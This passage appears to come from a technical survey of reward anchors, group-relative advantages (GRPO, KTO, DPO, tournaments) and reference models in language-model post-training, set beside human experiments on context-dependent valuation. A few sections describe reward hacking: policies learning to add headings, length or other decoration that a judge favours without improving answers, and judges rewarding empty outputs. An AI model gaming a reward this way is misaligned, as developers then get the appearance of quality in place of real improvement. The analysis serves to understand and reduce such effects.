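A desirable response has value $\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))$, and an undesirable one has value $\lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))$. Training maximises the average value. The reference point $z_0$ acts as an anchor, although it is a score rather than a response. In theory, it is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average of $r$ over the policy's own responses.

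Calculating that average would mean sampling new responses throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, average $r$ over these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. If four pairs give 0.6, −0.2, 0.9 and −0.1, then $z_0$ is 0.3. The estimate is biased but takes little compute. It also discourages solutions that make the stored responses more probable whatever the prompt, because $z_0$ then rises along with $r$ and the policy gains little.

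Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) leaves out the kink that Kahneman and Tversky's value curve has at the reference point. The original curve caused numerical problems, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the logistic function, which is smooth and steepest at the reference point. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ depend on a response's label, not on which side of $z_0$ it lies, so a desirable response gets the same weight whether training has made it more or less probable.

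The curve flattens at both ends, so examples far from the reference point hardly affect training. This helps when those examples are mislabelled, but hurts when they are good responses that are hard for the policy to learn.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also varied parts of the method separately, so theirs is one of the few training experiments to isolate a reference point. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks).

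| Training method | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with log-logistic curve | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with desirable examples at half weight | 47.0 | 30.5 |

Removing the reference point lowered scores by about four points on some tests but barely changed them on two others, one of general knowledge and one of programming. Changing the shape of the curve had a larger effect. With a straight line, the policy can gain without limit by making undesirable responses less probable, which may explain why the score on BBH collapsed.

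The setting in the last row is the closest to human loss aversion, since it counts undesirable examples twice as heavily as desirable ones, and it did badly on BBH. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable examples equal or slightly greater total weight, though they suggest the opposite may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic output. So loss aversion doesn't seem to be what makes the method work.

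Later comparisons of KTO with DPO disagree. *Bathys* (2026), which describes models that search the web, tested both methods on 200 questions. With nine billion parameters, KTO raised accuracy from 53.5% to 57.0%, while DPO lowered it to 49.5%. With 27 billion, KTO gained 1.5 points and DPO lost 1.5. The methods differ by 15 questions for the smaller model but only six for the larger one, so the second result could easily be chance.

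*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that the ranking of KTO and DPO depends on model size. With three billion parameters, KTO reached 15.3% and DPO 14.4%, a difference well within the variation between DPO runs. With seven billion, DPO led with 83.9% to KTO's 80.2%. In the original experiments, KTO's advantage appeared only in the larger models, so the two studies found opposite effects of model size. Tuning may account for some of this discrepancy, because KTO usually needs a learning rate two to ten times as high as DPO's. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the reference point, because KTO and DPO differ in several other ways.

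### Tipping a close comparison

A policy near a jump can get past it by improving its answer or by adding something the judge likes that doesn't make the answer better. Suppose the anchor again has quality 4, and the judge counts headings as worth 0.3 units of quality, although the policy's penalty for adding them is only 0.001. Under the jump, the policy now does best by adding headings and letting quality fall to just above 3.7. Under the smooth reward of $q/8$, the policy also adds headings, but still does best at a quality of 8.

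Noise spreads this effect out but doesn't remove it. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a feature worth half a point raises an evenly matched response's chance of winning from 50% to 62%. For a response four points ahead, the same feature raises it only from 98.2% to 98.9%. An anchor close to the policy's level therefore gives the clearest signal about quality, but also the largest reward for decoration. Half a point of real quality would raise the reward just as much, so what the policy learns depends on whether quality or decoration is easier to produce. The policy is likely to favor decoration more as real improvements get harder to find.

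Judges are also least reliable when a comparison is close, as the best-of-N study described earlier found. Some model judges have even awarded wins to outputs with no content.

Length is probably the easiest feature for a policy to exploit. In *Elo-Evolve*, correcting for length removed most of the gain in win rate from training against the larger opponents. Those win rates cover all comparisons, so they don't show how much of the effect came from close ones.

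Position is different because a policy can't learn to appear first. It instead shifts the quality a response needs to beat the anchor. If the judge adds one unit of quality to whichever response comes first, a policy that always comes first only needs to get past 3, while one that always comes second needs to get past 5.

### Smoothing the threshold

The most direct remedy is to base the reward on how much better or worse a response is than the anchor. If the judge reports this margin, the developer can turn the jump into something close to the $q/8$ slope. But judging a margin is harder than picking a winner, and it brings back the context effects that distort rating scales. A reward that keeps rising above the anchor also loses the protection against reward hacking that a ceiling provides.

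Averaging over several anchors breaks one large jump in reward into smaller ones. With anchors of quality 1, 3, 5 and 7, each anchor a response beats adds 0.25 to the reward, while raising quality by the two units between neighbouring anchors subtracts 0.10. The reward is therefore highest just above 7. Averaging takes four comparisons per response instead of one, and it works only if the anchors are spread out in quality. Four anchors between 3.8 and 4.1 would leave the policy just above 4.1.

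A developer can reduce the effect of position by having the judge compare each pair in both orders and averaging the results, but this doubles the number of comparisons. With judges as inconsistent as those Awuni and colleagues tested, more than half of the pairs would also get a split verdict and a reward of 0.5, which carries little information about quality. Choosing the order at random gives the same reward on average with one comparison per pair, but the reward is noisier.

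Neither version helps with length or headings, because these stay the same wherever the response appears. A developer can subtract a penalty for each extra word, but this may discourage answers that need to be long. A strict word limit is simpler, but it creates another abrupt change in reward.

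## Rewards rescaled by other outcomes in the same context

Many training methods compare each response with the policy's other responses to the same prompt instead of with an outside anchor, so the same response can earn a higher reward when the others are worse. People who learn from rewards similarly remember how an option compared with its alternatives better than how much reward it gave.

### Preferring 7.5 cents to 25

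Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, had 60 people learn by trial and error which abstract symbol was better in each of four fixed pairs. People could win €1 in one pair, win 10 cents in another, lose €1 in a third and lose 10 cents in the fourth. The better symbol in a winning pair paid out 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. Afterwards, people chose between symbols from different pairs, without feedback.

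The worse €1 symbol is worth 25 cents per choice on average, and the better 10-cent symbol is worth 7.5 cents. Yet people picked the better 10-cent symbol in 71% of the final choices that included it, and the worse €1 symbol in only 41%.

The model that best explained these choices gives each outcome a value $v$ that mixes the amount of money with a relative value:

$$v = (1-\omega)\,r_{\text{money}} + \omega\,r_{\text{relative}}$$

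The relative value is 1 for the better outcome in a pair and 0 for the worse one, whatever the amounts, so winning 10 cents counts as much as winning €1 or avoiding a loss. The weight $\omega$ averaged about 0.5. At that weight, the 10-cent symbol is worth 0.41 on average and the €1 symbol 0.25, which reproduces the mistake. The 10-cent symbol is worth more whenever $\omega$ exceeds 0.26.

Relative values also help learning by stopping small stakes from producing a weak learning signal. People with a higher $\omega$ did better on the 10-cent pairs during learning but worse in the final test. Relative values mattered more in the second half of learning than in the first. In the experiment where people sometimes saw what the other symbol would have paid, $\omega$ was 0.58, compared with 0.34 in the other experiment.

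### Adjusting to the range or reaching a goal

The usual explanation for context-sensitive valuation is range adaptation, in which an outcome's value depends only on its position between the worst and best outcomes in its context. Unlike range-frequency theory, it ignores the outcome's rank. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, propose instead that people feel rewarded for reaching the goal of picking the best option available, and add this reward to the money they receive.

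Both explanations predict the usual mistakes. Molinaro and Collins reanalysed data from Gold and colleagues on 75 people, 47 of whom had schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder. When choosing between the better option from a losing pair and the worse option from a winning pair, people chose correctly only 40% of the time. In a dataset of 800 people, 42% of choices between a 25% chance of 10 points and a 75% chance of 1 point were correct.

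To separate the explanations, Molinaro and Collins ran an experiment with two sets of three options, with the options in each set paying about 14, 50 and 86 points. In one set, the middle option often appeared with only the worst option. In the other, it often appeared with only the best. Both sets had the same range, so range adaptation predicts that people will value the two middle options equally. But when people chose between them, they picked the one that had usually been paired with the worst option 76% of the time. They also estimated its payout at 56 points and the other's at 39.

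The result held in a second sample. Range adaptation would make the same prediction if people treated each pair as a separate context with its own range. That is less likely, because Molinaro and Collins got the same result when the unavailable option stayed visible. The older datasets are less clear, since the goal explanation fitted more people in two of them but range adaptation fitted slightly more in the data from Bavard and colleagues.

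Range adaptation resembles a training reward that rescales a group's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. The goal explanation resembles a reward for winning a comparison, which also depends on how good the competing responses are.

The mistake seems to be common across cultures. *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* (Anlló, Bavard and colleagues, 2023) tested 561 people in 11 countries. When choosing between a 25% chance of 10 points and a 75% chance of 1 point, they correctly picked the first only 33% of the time, and less than half the time in every country. When the researchers described the same options in full, about 60% of choices were correct, so a dislike of risk can't explain the mistake.

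### The same mistake in language models

Language models can make this mistake when they read about past rewards. In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) gave models a written record of payouts from eight slot machines and asked them to win as much money as possible. The machines came in four fixed pairs, with average payouts of $15 and $18 in the lowest pair and $33 and $36 in the highest. The models then had to choose between machines from different pairs.

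GPT-4 Turbo tended to prefer a machine that had been the better of its pair over a machine from another pair that paid $3 more. The bias grew when the record stated the comparison explicitly, for example that one machine had paid "4 dollars more" than the other. In that condition, Llama 2 70B chose the $33 machine over the $18 one in only 6 of 30 runs. The bias disappeared when the researchers asked the models to estimate each machine's payout before choosing.

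*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, tested four models on five tasks. Spelling out the comparisons raised accuracy on the original pairs from 75% to 82% but lowered it on new combinations from 77% to 73%. People show roughly the same trade-off.

Both studies ran between December 2023 and April 2024 and used models far weaker than current ones. The models learned only from text in the prompt, so the experiments show how a model might use rewards it reads about, not what happens when rewards change its parameters.

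### GRPO step by step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The policy generates a group of responses, typically 4 to 16, and a judge or an automatic check scores them. A response's group-relative advantage is the number of standard deviations its score is above or below the group's mean. This advantage determines whether training raises or lowers the probability of every token in the response, and how strongly.

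Suppose one of eight answers is right and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right answer's rescaled reward is (1 − 0.125)/0.33 = +2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If seven are right, each right answer gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65, as in the earlier example of seven wins and one loss.

The full formula, as given in *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), also limits how far one batch can move the policy. For each token, it divides the current probability by the probability when the policy wrote the response, and stops rewarding changes beyond a set range. If the limit is 20% and a response has an advantage of +2.65, further increases in a token's probability aren't rewarded once it has risen by 20%. The formula also averages over the tokens in each response, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000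 tokens has a tenth of the weight it would have in a wrong answer of 100 tokens.

In terms of the model for human choices, GRPO has an $\omega$ of 1, because only a response's standing in its group counts.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

With fresh samples, subtracting the mean has little effect on the target, as shown earlier, but dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. The table shows this for groups of eight with rewards of 1 and 0. The last two columns give the total advantage of all the right answers in the group, a simple measure of how strongly the prompt affects the update.

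| Right answers in eight | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Total push without dividing | Total push with dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.88 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 1.50 | 3.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.88 | 2.65 |

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group gives very hard and very easy prompts more relative influence. With eight answers per group, the division reduces the effect of an evenly split group from 2.3 times that of a group with one right answer to 1.5 times.

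In large groups, dividing multiplies a prompt's average update by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the policy's chance of answering correctly. This factor is 2 when $p$ is 50%, 3.3 when it is 10% or 90%, and 10 when it is 1% or 99%. Training then maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average of $p$. In an earlier example, training could raise success either from 5% to 10% on a hard prompt or from 60% to 80% on an easy one. On this scale, the gains are 0.19 and 0.44, so the easy prompt's gain is still larger, but by a factor of 2.3 instead of 4. A rise from 90% to 95% is also a gain of 0.19, because dividing increases the weight of prompts the policy nearly always gets right as much as those it nearly always gets wrong.

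As the earlier example of logistic rewards showed, dividing by the group's standard deviation also magnifies small differences, including a judge's errors. Suppose four poems score 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and four recipes score 6.97, 6.99, 7.01 and 7.03. Both groups get the same advantages, from −1.34 to +1.34. If the recipes really differ by that little, the policy can learn from differences that would otherwise barely affect it, just as people learned about the 10-cent symbols. But if the judge's scores vary by a tenth of a point from one reading to the next, most of the update for the recipes is noise.

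Some methods leave out the division. The best known is Dr. GRPO, which also stops averaging over each response's length. *Tournament-GRPO* compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO for training a model to search the web and write reports. The table shows their scores on a benchmark of research reports.

| How the judge scored each report | Passes through the data | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 1 | 38.6 | 36.0 |
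| One overall score | 2 | 32.1 | 37.4 |
| Separate scores for several criteria | 1 | 42.8 | 37.0 |
| Separate scores for several criteria | 2 | 41.2 | 37.5 |

GRPO did better in three of the four comparisons, but each method had only one training run per scoring scheme. Dr. GRPO also treats length differently, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of the division itself.

Subtracting the group's mean can discourage correct outputs even without dividing. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei et al., 2026) subtracts the mean without dividing when training a model to judge stories. A right verdict earns 0.5 if the model was confident and 1.5 if it was unsure, so that training puts less weight on what the model has already learned. Suppose all the verdicts in a group are right, and half of them are confident. The mean is 1, so each confident verdict gets an advantage of −0.5, and the update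 makes it less likely even though it is right.

### Wrong answers that beat the average

A wrong answer can also get a positive advantage if most of the other answers in its group are much worse. This requires rewards with several levels, because when every wrong answer earns 0, none can be above the group's mean.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed this in *CoRPO* while training a model to check solutions to coding and mathematics problems. The model rated two solutions, and its reward was 1 or 0.5 if it rated the correct one higher, and −1 or −2 if it did not. In one case, the model narrowly preferred the wrong solution and earned −1. The group's mean reward was −1.125, so this mistake got an advantage of +0.125. In one early training batch, 18% of responses were mistakes with a positive advantage.

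Their remedy is to set a floor under the baseline, at the lowest reward that counts as correct:

$$b = \max(\text{floor},\ \text{group mean})$$

With a floor of 0, the mistake above gets −1. Once the policy is usually right, the mean rises above the floor and the method works like ordinary GRPO. The share of responses that used the group's mean rose from about 30% early in training to 80% later.

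By the earlier argument about baselines, the average update is the same even when the baseline causes some mistakes to be reinforced. Suppose a policy makes a mild mistake (reward −1) half the time and a severe one (−2) half the time. The advantages are +0.5 and −0.5 with a baseline of −1.5, and −1 and −2 with a baseline of 0. With a baseline of 0, mild mistakes still become more probable on average, because the update lowers the probability of severe mistakes more and the probabilities must sum to 1.

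The floor does change how correct answers become more probable. When all eight responses in a group are wrong, the floor makes each of them less probable, so everything the policy didn't write becomes more probable, including the correct answers. With the group's mean, correct answers become more probable only once the policy writes one, and then the increase is large. This difference in timing could change what the policy learns if there are limits on how far each batch can move the policy, or if old samples are reused.

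The measured effects were small. The table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | With floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0 | 47.2 |

Garg and colleagues conclude that the floor helps a model generalise to new subjects. Their evidence is a gain of 1.5 points in one direction and 0.2 in the other, but accuracy on the training subject fell by about 1.5 points both times. The floor also needs a score that separates right answers from wrong ones, which a developer may not have for poems or advice.

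### A random response as the anchor

For writing, developers can have a judge compare the responses in a group instead of scoring them. The simplest way is to pick one at random as the anchor, often called the pivot, and compare the rest with it. In *Writing-Zero*, a response gets +1 if it beats the pivot and −1 otherwise, and this number serves directly as the advantage. Jia and colleagues also tried using a good response from an earlier round as the anchor, but found it soon became too weak as the policy improved.

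On average, this reward ranks responses by how many others they beat, but any single reward depends heavily on which pivot is drawn. A middling response gets +1 against a weak pivot and −1 against a strong one. To avoid extreme pivots, Jia and colleagues discard a prompt when nearly all its rewards agree (at least 13 in a group of 16). If the judge always prefers the better response and counts ties as losses, this removes the four best and three worst possible pivots, so the rule would discard about 44% of prompts.

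Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model this way raised its score on the company's own writing test from 1.23 to 3.84. The same model trained with GRPO and an ordinary reward model scored only 2.83, and its answers degenerated into gibberish. The pivot method's answers were also about 30% shorter and contained about a seventh as much text explaining how well they met the request.

The difference was smaller when training started from a model that had already learned from writing examples. Human evaluators preferred the pivot version in 28 of 166 comparisons and the version trained with a reward model in 18, and rated the rest as ties. That gap could easily be due to chance. The two methods also used different judges, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the pivot contributed. The pairwise judge was less accurate than the reward model on the company's writing preferences (57.5%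 against 64.7% on one set), which suggests that accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well a judge works in training.

The gibberish policy also scored highest on WritingBench, the public benchmark that *Writing-RL* used to compare anchors of different strength. This is a good reason to give little weight to small differences in WritingBench scores.

### All pairs and tournaments

Comparing every pair of responses removes the randomness of picking one as the pivot, but it takes more judgements. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods and judges each pair in both orders. Eight responses need 56 judgements for all pairs and 14 with a random pivot. In this version, a response's reward is its average score across its comparisons, which keeps more detail than a win or a loss.

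Tournaments fall between the two in how much compute they need. In the simplest version of *Tournament-GRPO*, eight reports pair off at random, and the four winners each earn a point and pair off again, until one is left. After one or more tournaments, the method rescales the total points so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, which is the formula for range adaptation. The table compares the methods, and its first row averages five ways of scoring each report alone.

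| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Hours for first pass | Score after one pass | Score after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each report scored alone | 8 | 11 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| All pairs | 28 | 89 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One tournament | 7 | 60 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 63 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 68 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

On average, comparing reports with each other clearly did better than scoring each one alone, though one method of scoring alone reached 50.7 after two passes, the same as comparing all pairs. That method rescales the scores for each criterion separately before adding them, so a criterion on which the reports hardly differ still affects the total.

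It is less certain that tournaments do better than all pairs. Three tournaments gave the best score in the table after one pass but the worst of the four tournament scores after two, so chance probably plays a large part. The paper reports a lead of 4.5 points, but this compares the best of ten tournament settings with a single run of all pairs. The ten settings averaged 51.8 after two passes, only 1.2 points above all pairs, and ranged from 46.0 to 55.1. The model that judged the reports in training also graded them on the benchmark, which may favour every method that used its comparisons.

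More judge calls also don't always mean more hours. One tournament used fewer calls than scoring each report alone but took more than five times as long. A likely reason is that the judge has to read two long reports at a time, and each round has to wait for the one before.

Using a tournament to rank reports changes more than the amount of compute needed. If the judge always prefers the better report, the points from many tournaments give the following advantages under GRPO.

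| Rank among eight | Advantage, all pairs | Advantage, many tournaments |
|---|---|---|
| Best | +1.53 | +2.32 |
| Second | +1.09 | +0.61 |
| Fourth | +0.22 | −0.21 |
| Worst | −1.53 | −0.96 |

Tournaments give most of the reward to the best report and discourage the fourth-best, even though it is better than half the group. This could speed up learning if the judge can reliably identify the best report, but could make training unstable if it can't. With only one tournament, rewards also depend on the luck of the draw, since the second-best report has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and earning nothing.

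### When nothing outside the group sets the standard

A policy that learns only from comparisons between its own responses always stays close to its anchor in quality, so the saturation described earlier is much less of a problem. But the developer can no longer tell from the reward whether the policy is improving. When every response is compared with every other, the average win share is always 50%, however good the policy is. *Tournament-GRPO* therefore uses the reward curve only to check that the reward calculation is working, and measures progress on a separate benchmark.

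A fault that every response shares also drops out of the reward. If all eight reports invent a source and the judge deducts three points from each, every advantage stays the same. The policy gets no information about how to avoid the fault unless at least one report avoids it. If only one does, that report gains a large advantage and the policy can learn from it.

An outside anchor is only a partial fix here. If all eight reports lose to an anchor with real sources, they all get a reward of 0, and GRPO again provides no learning signal. The developer would at least see the low win rate and could respond, for example by adding good reports to the training data. A floor under the baseline would make all eight reports less likely, but it wouldn't show the policy what to write instead.

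The standard can also drift. Suppose a judge adds half a point for every 100 extra words, whether or not they are useful. As shown earlier, half a point matters a lot in an even comparison but hardly at all when one response is already far ahead. Responses from the same group stay evenly matched as they all get longer, so the incentive to write more never fades. With a fixed 200-word anchor of the same quality, that incentive would nearly vanish by the time the policy's responses reached 1,000 words.

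This is a deduction, and such drift isn't inevitable. In *Writing-Zero*, the policy's only anchors were its own responses, yet it wrote shorter answers than the policy trained on a reward model. If the judge gives little reward for padding, training won't push the policy to add it, whichever anchor is used.

### Why a policy doesn't repeat the human mistake

People in these experiments made mistakes when they had to choose between options from different contexts. In training, a policy only chooses between possible responses to the same prompt, never between a poem for one user and a recipe for another. Subtracting a group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation doesn't change the order of those responses. A policy free to choose its answer to each prompt separately would therefore still do best by giving the one with the highest reward.

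Because prompts share parameters, the rescaling distorts which prompts training prioritises, but it doesn't teach the policy that a bad poem is better than a good recipe.

A developer can repeat the human mistake by reusing group-relative rewards outside their group. Suppose four poems have quality 1, 1, 1 and 3, and four recipes have quality 8, 9, 9 and 10. The best poem gets an advantage of +1.73 and the worst recipe gets −1.41. If the developer selected the responses with the highest advantages across all prompts to train another model, they would keep the poem of quality 3 and discard the recipe of quality 8. Pooling ratings from different batches causes the same problem, as described earlier.

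The analogy also fails over time because a policy's group consists of its own responses, which change as it learns. The symbols in the human experiments paid the same throughout, so a good choice stayed good. A summary that earned +1.4 in the first week of training might earn −1.4 in the last, because the other responses in its group have improved.

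## The reference model that the policy is held close to

An anchor affects how much reward each response earns. What a policy learns also depends on its reference model, the frozen model that a KL penalty keeps the policy close to. Two policies trained with the same rewards and penalties can end up with very different styles because their reference models differ.

### The best policy under a penalty

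For a single prompt, training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Giving response $y$ slightly more probability changes this total at a rate of $r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta$. At the optimum, the rate is the same for every response, since otherwise the policy could gain by moving probability from one response to another. Solving for $\pi$ gives

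$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the numerators over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), which sets out a version of this proof, describes the result as the original policy tilted exponentially by the reward.

Suppose a policy can write in a plain style or a florid one, the plain style earns 1 point more, and $\beta = 0.5$. The formula multiplies the reference model's odds of writing plainly by $e^{1/0.5}$, or 7.4. If the reference model writes plainly 10% of the time, the optimal policy does so 45% of the time. If the reference model writes plainly half the time, the optimal policy does so 88% of the time.

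| Plain style under the reference model | Optimum, $\beta = 0.5$ | Optimum, $\beta = 0.25$ | Optimum, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 45% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 7% | 36% | 99.6% |
| One in a million | 0.0007% | 0.005% | 2.2% |

Choosing a reference model is much like adding a term to the reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, switching from a reference model that uses the plain style 10% of the time to one that uses it 50% of the time has the same effect on the optimum as adding 1.1 points to the plain style's reward.

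### Habits that persist and answers that stay rare

The optimal policy keeps the reference model's habits where they don't affect the reward. Suppose the reference model opens 80% of its emails with "I hope this finds you well", the judge ignores the phrase, and the phrase is equally common in good and bad emails. The optimal policy then also uses it 80% of the time.

According to *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), the formula gives no incentive to change the balance between correct answers, yet recent studies find that training on right-or-wrong rewards makes outputs less diverse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation for cases where the penalty is weak (small $\beta$). A language model can easily learn to give one correct answer every time, but it may be unable to remove the wrong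 answers while keeping the reference model's exact mix of correct ones. When $\beta$ is small, avoiding wrong answers matters more than keeping that mix, so the model tends to collapse onto a few answers.

Answers that the reference model almost never gives stay rare unless their reward is much higher than that of other answers. With $\beta = 0.5$, a one-in-a-million answer needs a reward lead of 6.9 points to reach a 50% probability, but a win-or-lose reward can give it a lead of at most 1. An answer could therefore beat the anchor every time and still hardly ever appear. The reference model and the penalty set this limit, regardless of how good the anchor is.

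Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, tried to raise this ceiling while keeping the penalty. They multiply the reference model's probabilities by a guide function, for example one that favours text where the model is unsure how to continue. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for mathematics, this increased both the share of problems solved on the first attempt and the share solved at least once in 256 attempts.

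### The implicit reward in Direct Preference Optimization

DPO uses the same formula to learn from pairs of responses without a reward model. Han and colleagues show the step, which is to solve the formula for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. DPO treats the first term as the policy's implicit reward and puts it into the Bradley-Terry loss. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the loss is

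$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

The reference model is now part of the loss. Suppose raters prefer the plain style in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of 1 point. With these same rater choices, unlimited data and $\beta = 0.5$, DPO trains the policy to write plainly 45% of the time if the reference model does so 10% of the time, and 88% of the time if the reference model does so half the time.

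The reference model also affects how much the policy learns from each pair. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-DPO* that DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-d)$, where $d$ is the difference in implicit reward. The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference model, so every $d$ starts at 0 and every weight at 0.5.

One method trains a policy in the usual way, then starts again from the original model with the trained policy as the reference model. Suppose the original model gives the preferred response in a pair 10% of the time and the rejected one 90%. If the first round of training raised the preferred response's probability to 45%, the pair starts the second round with a weight of 0.73. If the first round lowered it to 5%, the weight is 0.41. The second round therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model learned in the first.

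Pan and colleagues tested this on four Llama and Qwen models, using either DPO or SimPO, which has no reference model, for the first round. The second round raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by an average of 2.5 points. Extra training doesn't explain the gain, since one Llama model scored 36.3% after one pass of DPO, 35.2% after two, and 39.3% with the new method.

A weaker effective penalty may explain some of the improvement, because tilting an already tilted model moves the optimum further from the original model. For two of the four models, ordinary DPO worked best with the smallest $\beta$ the researchers tried, so a smaller one might have done better. For the other two, it worked best with a $\beta$ inside the tested range, but they also improved, by 3.0 and 1.1 points when the first round used DPO.

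### Updating the reference model as training proceeds

A developer can also update the reference model within a single training run. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) tried two ways to do this in TR-DPO, a variant of DPO. A hard update copies the policy into the reference model at fixed intervals, while a soft update partially blends the policy's parameters into it at every step. Each hard update resets the implicit rewards to zero, so training on pairs the policy has already learned pushes it further.

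With an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the length-controlled win rate was 18.2% for ordinary DPO, 27.3% with soft updates to the reference model and 27.7% with hard updates. The gain was only about three points when training started from the developer's instruction-trained version. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the ordinary DPO scores from an earlier paper whose set-up they copied, so differences between the two sets of runs may account for part of the gap.

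Their own side-by-side tests were less one-sided. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on dialogue and summarisation, using DPO and two related methods. Hard updates to the reference model beat keeping it fixed in 15 of 18 comparisons, while soft updates did so in 10.

They also tried several values of $\beta$ and measured how far each policy had moved from the original model. Among policies that had moved equally far, GPT-4 gave higher ratings to those trained with an updated reference model than to those trained with a fixed one, and the difference was largest among policies that had moved a long way. Weakening the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model did not produce the same result.

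### Resets in reinforcement learning

In theory, resetting the reference model to the current policy has the same effect as weakening the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that $k$ rounds of training, each run to its optimum and followed by a reset, lead to the same policy as one round with a penalty of $\beta/k$. In the example, two rounds with $\beta = 0.5$ raise the plain style's share from 10% to 45% and then to 86%, matching the table's figure for $\beta = 0.25$.

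Their experiments gave a different result. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a large reward model in place of human raters. The large model labelled the data used to train a smaller reward model, which provided the rewards for training the policy. The large model also judged the final summaries, and the table shows how often it preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

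| Policy | Fixed reference model | Reset every 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smallest Pythia model, no fixed $\beta$ matched the resets, and neither did a $\beta$ that shrank on the schedule the theory suggests. After 1,200 steps, the smaller reward model gave similar scores with and without resets, but the larger one gave the policy trained with resets a much higher score.

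Ackermann and colleagues think resetting the reference model helps because each round of training continues long after the reward has levelled off. The policy then settles where small changes to its parameters hardly affect the reward, and the smaller reward model was also more accurate there. The resets did not help DPO in the same experiments. TR-DPO, which adds resets to DPO, scored within two points of ordinary DPO for all four models.

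Developers also use resets to keep long training runs from stalling. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). ProRL's premise is that the penalty for distance from a fixed reference model eventually outweighs the reward and stops the policy from improving. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports replacing the reference model every 400 steps when training a 32-billion-parameter model.

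In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model through eight successive runs, resetting the reference model when validation scores fell or stopped rising. Accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles, though part of the gain on logic puzzles came from learning the required answer format.

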